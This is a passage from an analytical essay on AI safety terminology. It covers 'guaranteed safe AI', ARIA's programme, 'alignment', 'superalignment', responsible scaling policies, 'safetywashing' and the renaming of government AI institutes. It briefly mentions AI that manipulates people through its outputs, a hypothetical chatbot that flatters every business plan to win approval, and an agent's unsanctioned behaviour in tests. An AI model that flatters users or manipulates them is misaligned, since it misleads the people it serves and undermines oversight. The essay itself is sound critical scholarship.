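P(the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

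A limit of one in 10,000 is neither zero nor 1%. But Dickson's point about adversaries still matters, because it depends on what the limit covers. If it applies to each attempt to misuse a machine, and every attempt has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, then someone who tries 10,000 times succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the limit covers the machine's entire time in use, repeated attempts cannot raise the risk above one in 10,000, but such a limit is much harder to prove. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "guaranteed safe" which kind of limit researchers mean.

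Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they repeatedly say that harm should be provably impossible. Still, critics who assume that "guaranteed safe AI" always means zero risk are objecting to an ordinary reading of the name that Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly reject.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to decide what to forbid. One forum commenter who favours proof-carrying software pointed out that proving a program does what its owner wants is much easier than proving it won't harm anything else. For instance, a series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. Ruling that out would require describing every way other people's systems can break.

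Manipulation is even harder to specify. Another commenter asked how a specification could stop an AI from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that requiring a chatbot never to give "harmful" advice would be very difficult, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. They mainly reply that other approaches to AI safety also need some statement of what the system should do. That is mostly true, but people can correct an informal statement as problems appear, whereas a proof applies only to the statement as written.

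One defender of the approach suggested avoiding the problem by not letting people talk directly to very powerful AI systems. Instead, the systems would produce designs for particular uses, and other people would check the designs before using them. A critic replied that a malicious system might still influence people through its designs, and that one would expect more assurance from something called "guaranteed safe". Only the second of these objections depends on the name.

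### Objections to the word "guaranteed"

Some critics object mainly to the word "guarantee". Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring AI systems while they run is an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if researchers really believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism if "guarantee" has its everyday meaning. Monitoring makes sense under the technical meaning, because Dalrymple and colleagues want it to detect when the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

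A researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI made a similar criticism. This researcher regards the method as one of several imperfect layers of protection that cover each other's gaps, and said that if colleagues agree, "guaranteed safe AI" is a misnomer. Ammann had already written that she did not consider the approach a complete solution to AI risk.

The table groups the main objections by whether they would still apply if the agenda were called "conditional safety bounds for AI" and the papers were otherwise unchanged.

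| Objection | Still applies under the modest name? |
|---|---|
| World models will be either inaccurate or too cautious to be useful | Yes |
| Nobody can write a specification for harm or manipulation | Yes |
| Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of designs "provably safe for humans" | Yes, because the claim is in their text |
| No method can guarantee zero risk | Not against Dalrymple and colleagues, but yes against claims that harm is impossible |
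| Monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee | No |
| One imperfect layer of protection is not a guarantee | No |
| Nobody has demonstrated a system of the kind promised | Yes, though it would seem less damning |

Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware, meaning software that companies announce but never deliver. He said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. A defender replied in early 2025 that the criticism was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and nobody had promised a major project by then. A bold name probably makes people impatient sooner, but an agenda with a modest name would also have to produce results eventually.

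Most of these objections would still apply if the agenda had a different name. They come from people who had read the papers or attended the workshops, so they are better evidence of the agenda's technical problems than of its reputation. Readers who had seen only the name would be less likely to write down their objections, and there would be no record of someone who decided against applying for a job or grant because "guaranteed" sounded like hype.

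### What ARIA promised in 2024

ARIA, the British funder, named its programme "Safeguarded AI". The name implies that something protects people from the AI, but doesn't specify how well. ARIA used stronger language on its early programme page, where it said it would develop "quantitative safety guarantees" and repeated the comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The phrase soon reached the press. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) explained it as "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result from a particular action". The reporter kept the word "probabilistic" but turned a limit on the chance of harm into a guarantee of no harm. This is only one article, but it shows how technical and general readers could understand the same sentence differently.

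Dalrymple wanted the programme to change the expectations of companies and governments. He thought they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees if they believed the necessary research would be quick and profitable enough. In a simple model, he assumed that they currently expected the research to take 30 years and to deliver 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful programme would change these figures to 13 years and 6%, which he calculated would make cooperation rational. He thought the true figures might be 10 years and 20%.

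These numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, but they are relevant to the suspicion that researchers choose bold language to raise unrealistic hopes. Dalrymple's plan would have worked even if others had remained more pessimistic than he was.

The definition of a guarantee loosened during 2024. The edition of the thesis subtitled "Constructing safety by design" has the same version number as the one that promised "guaranteed safety", but its text is later. In it, Dalrymple widened the machine learning work to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", which he placed at levels 7 to 9 of the verifier scale. He and his colleagues had said that strong guarantees require a level above 7. He also changed a caption describing a workflow "to produce safe AI systems" to refer to "safe deployments of AI". He did not connect these edits with the new subtitle, and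 said he widened the scope to include more approaches.

### How the programme changed

By the time ARIA cancelled its competition for a machine learning team in November 2025, Dalrymple thought it would probably end without a winner. The agency put more effort into tools for checking proofs and models. Dalrymple's idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

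ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, one reason was that companies had openly released powerful AI with dangerous uses, when ARIA had originally planned for the possibility that they would not.

Ammann, who had become programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. By then ARIA had decided to spend the £18 million originally meant for machine learning on the tools instead. She attributed the change to rapid AI progress and the declining likelihood of international agreement, and did not mention criticism of the word "guaranteed" or doubts about world models.

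Both theses use "guarantee" and "assurance", but in different ways:

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| What would have a guarantee | An AI system's behaviour after deployment | Code, control systems and models that AI produces |
| Main use of "assurance" | What existing safety tests fail to provide | The name of the product, a "mathematical assurance toolkit" |
| International goal | Agreement to use powerful AI only with such safeguards | Making society more resilient |
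| First applications | Power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |

Ammann still promises "quantitative guarantees", so ARIA has not dropped the word "guarantee". But she uses it for things that engineers can already verify on a small scale, and she often states what the guarantee depends on. For example, she writes that any theorem in the planned database will be "guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)".

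This plan is closer to the part of the agenda that critics already liked. Hatfield-Dodds had said he was broadly a fan of using AI to write formally verified software, though he did not think it could replace other work on AI safety. This doesn't mean that he influenced ARIA, since rapid progress in AI would have made software a more attractive target anyway. The programme kept the name "Safeguarded AI" when it moved from power grids to firewalls, which would have been harder if the name had mentioned power grids.

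### Dalrymple's later views

Dalrymple stepped down as director in 2026 and became a technical adviser. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from that year, he said that the idea of Safeguarded AI was "not that we would prove that some AI is safe". Engineers would treat unsafe AI like uranium and keep it in a containment vessel. Inside the vessel, the AI would write software or train small, single-purpose neural networks and prove that they met certain criteria. People would take out and use only these products.

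Under the 2024 thesis, powerful AI also stayed behind a gatekeeper, but the final product was an autonomous AI system adapted from a leading model, with a proof about its behaviour. Dalrymple's 2026 description is therefore more modest than his original plan. It also fits "safeguarded" better than "guaranteed safe", because the uranium in it stays dangerous.

According to the podcast's notes, he estimates that tasks with provable safety could eventually account for 5% to 12% of the economy. He no longer believes that countries will agree to slow AI development, citing China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use formal proofs to show one another that they can cooperate, and then defend people against dangerous systems.

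He also now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, mainly because he thinks recent models have become wiser. He calls his evidence for this "radically empirical" and says he cannot pass it on to others. That might surprise readers who expected mathematical guarantees from him, but he still supports the verification work, and his new views don't affect whether any particular proof is correct.

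### What better theorem provers have changed

In 2023, people could reasonably object that proofs about software took too much work. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that humans had verified seL4 only with "gargantuan effort". They noted that AI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one test in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and predicted that it would soon be able to verify systems quickly and at scale. AI has since become far better at finding proofs that a computer can check, so this objection is now much weaker.

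Ammann says that AI tools will make it possible to verify large systems faster, and the podcast's notes say that ARIA's tools should be usable by the end of 2027. She also warns that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

The objections about models and specifications are as strong as before. In the chemical plant example, a better theorem prover can reduce ε, the proved limit on failure, but not δ, the chance that the model is wrong, or γ, the chance of a harm that the specification leaves out. Other uses of AI may reduce δ and γ. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise draft specifications and find cases in which two of them conflict.

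People would still have to decide which draft is right. If an AI prover showed in a second that a delivery robot never comes too close to a pedestrian, the robot's owners would still need someone to notice that the model left out cyclists.

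## Reactions to "aligned", "superalignment" and "responsible scaling"

Critics of "guaranteed safe AI" can look up what its advocates mean by a guarantee. "Alignment" is harder to criticise fairly because researchers use the word in several senses and often don't say which one they mean. "Responsible scaling" has a different problem, which is that the name implies that whoever adopts it is responsible.

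### From a worry about purposes to a training method

The concern that machines might pursue goals people don't really want is older than the term "alignment". *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure they really want the purpose they put into a machine. In the 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the problem under the name "Friendly AI". The term "alignment" caught on around 2014, when Stuart Russell called for intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values" and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, titled its research agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

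Aligning AI with human values or human interests is a very broad goal. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower one in a 2018 essay, "Clarifying 'AI alignment'". He called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Anwar and colleagues later used nearly the same definition, with the developer in place of the operator.

People next applied the word to a training method. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjust the first model until it scores well with the second. OpenAI announced a set of models made this way in 2022 under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Other companies adopted the method, and people began to call any model trained this way "aligned".

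A chatbot can be aligned in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose raters like answers that praise their business plans, and the trained chatbot praises every plan it sees. It is aligned in the training sense, but not by Christiano's definition if it is trying to win approval from a user who wants an honest opinion. A developer can easily document that a model went through the training, but nobody can reliably tell what a model is trying to do. The word's meaning has therefore drifted from something hard to check towards something easy to check, much as "reading comprehension" drifted towards meaning accuracy on particular datasets.

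### "Aligned" and "safe"

Kornai and colleagues complain of "something of a terminological confusion" between alignment and safety, and blame the popularity of alignment in technology circles. They regard alignment as one set of techniques, and not the best. Their main objection is that it has no well-defined target, because people disagree about morality within and between societies. This objection would still apply if alignment had a different name, such as "training on human ratings", because someone would still have to decide which humans' ratings to use.

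They propose letting an AI reason its way to ethics with a theorem prover, starting from a principle that the philosopher Alan Gewirth thought no rational agent could consistently deny. They call this path "inherently safe", although they admit that much of it is still a research plan. So they replace a vague word with a much stronger one that nuclear engineers had learned not to use for whole plants.

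Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the complaint more exactly. In safety engineering, a requirement states what somebody wants a system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system might cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what they wanted. One of her examples is a self-driving car:

- The system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane for a turn.
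- The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Khlaaf classes value alignment as a kind of system requirement. A car may meet such a requirement perfectly and still cause a crash. Khlaaf says that developers who treat value alignment as safety have been able to "abdicate safety".

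Khlaaf argues that well-meant specifications still lead to unforeseen harms, which engineers have to look for however good the intentions. This answers the possible objection that human values include not being run over, so a car aligned with them would respect both requirements. She is right, and her point holds for every sense of "aligned". But her charge that people confuse alignment with safety applies mainly to the narrower senses, and specialists such as Christiano and Anwar and colleagues already distinguish the two. Neither Khlaaf nor Kornai and colleagues measured how many people confuse them.

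A plainer name such as "instruction-following" would mostly remove the charge of confusion, since few people would assume that a machine that follows instructions is harmless. It would not address the complaint that AI companies skip proper hazard analysis.

### Whose values

A second group of critics says the word hides a choice. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. If a biased program damages somebody's chances of getting a job or a loan, "misalignment" seems too mild a word for the result. They also argue that the word suggests two well-defined things that only have to be lined up. But a developer has to choose between what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want and what would be good for them. These can differ, especially for people who have learned to expect little.

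Combining the wishes of many people is harder still, as an invented example shows. Three equally large groups of users disagree about how a chatbot should respond when a teenager asks about crash diets:

- The first would like a plain answer best, then an answer with a warning, then a refusal.
- The second would like a warning best, then a refusal, then a plain answer.
- The third would like a refusal best, then a plain answer, and a warning least, because they think warnings make the subject more enticing.

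Two of the three groups prefer a plain answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Whichever response the chatbot gives, two thirds of its users would prefer the same alternative. None of the three policies can be described as "aligned with its users", but someone still has to choose one.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their 2022 paper on instruction-following models that the training fitted the models to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. The raters were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Someone who read only that the models were "aligned" would not learn any of this.

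The renaming test also separates this complaint into an objection to the word and an objection to who decides. If companies spoke of models "trained on the ratings of 40 contractors", nobody could accuse them of using a euphemism. Critics could still ask why those 40 people should decide, and more critics probably would.

Bristow and colleagues also criticize the alternatives. They think "safety" is misleading when people use it only for the risk of human extinction, because a biased policing system affects people's safety too. They find "ethics", the usual name for research on such present harms, misleading because concern for future generations is also an ethical view.

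### One word for a whole field

A broad word has advantages for a young field, as Rip and Voß's account of umbrella terms would suggest. A logician at MIRI and an engineer who trains chatbots on human ratings have little in common technically, but both can say they work on alignment. They can then apply to the same funders and go to the same workshops without first agreeing on a definition. If each group had insisted on an exact name, a student hoping to enter the field would have found several tiny specialisms instead. This defence is plausible, but we cannot know how the field would have developed under a narrower name.

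Although "alignment" could cover both AI safety and AI ethics, the word has not united everyone in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use it for both safety research, on extreme risks and loss of control, and ethics research, on bias and other present harms. Bristow and colleagues use a capitalised "Alignment" only for the stereotype of the safety camp, which they contrast with "Ethics".

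Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the other 609 "mixed". They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that person's papers.

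Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people with the same label. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide between the fields is structural, not just rhetorical.

That figure overstates the divide, because the labelling method creates part of it. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would change the label of at least one of them. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, since shuffled labels no longer depend on who wrote papers together.

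Some of their other figures suggest a milder split. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had the mixed label. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the share was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few authors reflects the usual structure of co-author networks. Of the safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

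The two groups are divided, but the study can't show that a word caused the divide. They also differ in their training, their conferences and their views on which dangers are real, and renaming either field would not change that.

### "Superalignment"

In July 2023 OpenAI coined "superalignment" to mean the alignment of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, though a newcomer might well take "super" to describe the alignment. The company said its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it at very large scale to work on the rest of the problem.

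In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the goal was incredibly ambitious and that success was not guaranteed. The team's best-known result was much more modest than the name "superalignment" suggested, though that did not make the experiment less informative. The researchers tested whether a weak supervisor could get good work out of a stronger model, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. This was far better than its supervisor, but worse than GPT-4 could have done with correct labels.

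Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. CNBC noted the short interval in its headline. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%.

Critics relied much more on the promises than on the word "superalignment", because anyone could compare "four years" and "20%" with what happened, while ten months was too short for a company to visibly fail to deliver "superalignment". In this case the figures made failure easy to see, an effect that defenders of ambitious names attribute to the names themselves. The figures would have done this equally well for a team with a dull name, so the complaint about computing power passes the renaming test.

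The name may still have helped with recruitment, and it remained in use after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, and said he would continue the superalignment mission there. Sutskever co-founded a company named Safe Superintelligence, after the result it hopes to achieve. OpenAI's four-year timeline would have ended in July 2027.

### "Responsible scaling"

AI companies "scale" their models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous without better ones (AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It said in *Responsible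 Capability Scaling* that perhaps the most notable part was its commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its abilities outran its safety procedures.

Critics objected at once to the word "responsible". Such a policy should help to determine whether building larger models is responsible, but the name already implies that it is. Siméon Campos argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) that "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt if nobody could rule out a 1% risk of human extinction, which was the case, in his view, for the third of Anthropic's safety levels. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to eighty million deaths on average, and no other industry would call that responsible. However, being unable to rule out a 1% risk does not show that the risk is that high.

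Campos wanted to rename responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also disliked the name, and in *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* (2023) he suggested just "Scaling Policies" or "Conditional Pause Commitments".

Supporters of responsible scaling mostly defended the policies rather than the name. Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could dramatically reduce risk. He thought that even a preliminary one like Anthropic's helped, because it created urgency about protective measures and made a pause more likely if they weren't ready in time. He also said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, which answers readers who might take "responsible" to mean that the problem was under control. One forum commenter who also supported the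 policies shared the critics' dislike of "responsible", since it could suggest that the policies were sufficient. But the commenter cared more that the policies had a specific name, so that people could later distinguish them from better ones.

Some officials used the word "responsible" themselves. The British government advocated "Responsible Capability Scaling" in 2023, and Anthropic said it was heartened. Later lawmakers seem to have adopted the idea without the approving adjective. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, and California's law uses the term "frontier AI framework" for a policy of this kind. The wording shows that lawmakers could describe the policies without calling them responsible, but it doesn't show what they believed about them.

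OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" and Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" are similar policies with different names, which allows a rough natural experiment on how the name affects criticism. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference, critics say that policies of this kind lack clear figures for risk, limits on how much risk is tolerable, and any means of enforcement. Those objections apply to all three companies' policies, while the complaint that the name begs the question is specific to Anthropic's.

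### After Anthropic dropped the pause

Under Anthropic's original policy, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

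Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The argument about pausing may be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the commitment alone and knew that its rivals might not follow.

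Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that nobody should rely on any AI company's safety commitments. Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing, and that it had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harms such as chatbot errors (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Those outsiders felt let down because they had believed the policy meant something, which Khlaaf never had. Both reactions pass the renaming test, because the company removed the same clause whatever the document is called.

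The revision also weakens Christiano's defence, since one of the two benefits he saw in Anthropic's policy was that it made a pause more likely.

Anthropic kept the name, and Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by May 2026. Of the names people had suggested in 2023, some would have made that harder:

| Name | Who used or suggested it | Does it still fit after February 2026? |
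|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | As well as it ever did |
| Scaling Policy | Mowshowitz | Yes |
| Voluntary Safety Commitments | Campos | Yes, though the best-known commitment has gone |
| Conditional Pause Commitments | Mowshowitz | No, because the company no longer commits itself to pause alone |

"Responsible" expresses approval without describing what the policy contains, so the contents could change a great deal without making the name false. A company that had promised "Conditional Pause Commitments" would have had to rename the document when it removed the pause. Critics in 2023 objected that the name claimed too much, but it also committed the company to very little, which gave them more reason to object than they could have known.

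### "Safetywashing"

"Safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", and forum critics were already applying it to responsible scaling policies in 2023. The following year, Ren, Basart and colleagues used the term more precisely in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* They tested whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. For dozens of models, they combined each model's scores on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely the scores on each safety test correlated with it.

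Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. One such test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on other tests did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that capability accounts for about 64% of the variation between models' scores, if the relationship is linear. In a hypothetical case, a company's new model scores ten points higher on a safety test, and its greater capability alone would predict nine of those points. The company can truthfully report ten points of progress on safety, even though its safety researchers contributed at most one.

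Ren and colleagues proposed reserving the name "safety research" for goals that are empirically separable from general capability. This would stop companies from relabelling ordinary progress as safety. It would also have odd results. A method that makes models both safer and more capable might no longer count, and neither might getting a model to repeat fewer misconceptions just by making it bigger, even though this helps its users.

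The objection is correct, but it is mainly about a label, so the remedy is a better name. If everyone called TruthfulQA a test of common misconceptions, few people would cite a higher score as an advance in safety, and the correlation would be unremarkable.

The critics' own word, "washing", can be put to the same test. It implies that somebody meant to deceive, but a correlation can't reveal intentions, and researchers may sincerely believe that their test measures safety. The figures describe the models and tests of 2024, and both have changed since. More writers have adopted the word than the method. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite the study when describing criticism of treating alignment as a formal property that benchmarks can verify.

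### "Not a safe AI company"

Dan Hendrycks, the last author of the safetywashing study, directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but races to build it first. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

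Safety researchers signed alongside AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI and people who want AI built as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The vague wording may have made it easier for them to sign together, because people worried about extinction, discrimination or concentrated power can all agree that a company is "not safe" while meaning different things.

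The signatories also switch between two phrases with different meanings. They say that Anthropic portrays itself as "an AI safety company", which could mean only that it does research on AI safety, while "a safe AI company" is a claim about how dangerous the company or its products are. A firm can do a lot of safety research and still be dangerous, as a laboratory that studies deadly viruses can. By the standard that the IAEA's consultants set for reactors, nobody should call an AI company safe without naming the hazard it has removed, so the sentence would probably be true of every company that builds the most powerful models.

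Most of the charges pass the renaming test, because people could still object to a race towards self-improving AI, to the change in Anthropic's pause policy and to its lobbying if the company had never mentioned safety. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed the statement and the next day made a similar case about what the company does with its influence. Posting as So8res (2026), he wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that AI leaders excuse themselves by saying they can race more safely than their competitors. In his view, anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary.

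The charge about branding fails the test, but the branding helps explain why the signatories singled out one company. They say that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but that Anthropic "uniquely" presents itself as a safety company. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the press release for the statement, describes the target as a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its conduct. Here a name seems to have affected who was criticized more than the content of the criticism. The timing is another possible explanation. Anthropic was about to hold the largest share offering in history, so a campaigner who wanted attention would have chosen it that week whatever it called itself.

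Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, told the *New York Times* that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety", and has since worried publicly that AI is advancing too fast (Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). But Moskovitz sat in on board meetings as an observer, so he had much more information than a label. People who bought shares in November also had a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

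Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports a reply from Anthropic, though to questions about its wider break with the safety movement. A spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. A critic could accept this claim to be safer than the alternative and still sign the statement. Mowshowitz (2026) had taken roughly that position three weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

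Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On Rip and Voß's account, such quarrels over who belongs under an umbrella term are to be expected once the term becomes valuable. In nanotechnology, established scientists disowned Drexler, whereas Adler and the signatories want to deny the term to the richest organisation that uses it.

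## Government changes of name, from "AI safety" to "AI security"

By the time campaigners objected to Anthropic's use of the word "safety" in 2026, the British and American governments had dropped it from the names of their AI institutes. Official renamings are useful evidence about policymakers because officials choose the new names, explain them in public and leave records of what they did before and afterwards. But officials usually changed their policies as well, which makes it hard to tell what effect the new name had by itself.

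### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud.

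Kyle's department changed what the institute would work on in the same announcement. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. His objection passes the renaming test. If the institute ignores bias, keeping "safety" in its name would not help someone whom a biased program turns down for a loan.

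Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They had some grounds for this, since the tests the institute published in May 2024, nine months before the renaming, would all fit under either name. They covered five language models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents and how easily users could get round their safeguards.

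Some of the institute's later work fits "security" less well, including its support for alignment research, which the new name might suggest Britain had given up. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners that included Anthropic and Canada's AI Safety Institute. It has also reported on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during cybersecurity tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites that report among recent cases that have intensified concern about AI safety.

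### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was also set up in November 2023. It followed an executive order by President Biden whose title included the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025).

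In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. The old version listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills the institute expected of them. In the new one, the institute omitted all three and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from. One researcher told *Wired* anonymously that the administration had removed safety, fairness, misinformation and responsibility from the things it values in AI.

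Human flourishing and economic competitiveness are two of the three aims in Trump's January order, so the agreement's drafters were evidently following his policy. The missing words were therefore left out because priorities had changed, but their absence could still have had its own effects. A researcher who read the agreement might have described a project differently, much as American universities screen grant applications for politically sensitive terms, or decided not to take part.

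The institute kept "safety" in its name for another three months. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's new duties included testing AI for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

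The renamed center remained part of NIST, continued to test models, and still dealt with companies through voluntary agreements. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, before the renaming, so the new name can't explain her departure. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The old partnership agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination by race, gender and age. The center was still studying bias, but of a different kind, which nobody could have predicted from the words "standards" and "innovation" in its new name.

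### Four summits and their titles

The international AI summits lost the word "safety" earlier than the institutes did.

| Date and place | Title | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies made safety commitments, including a promise to publish safety frameworks |
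| February 2025, Paris | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain declined |
| February 2026, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |

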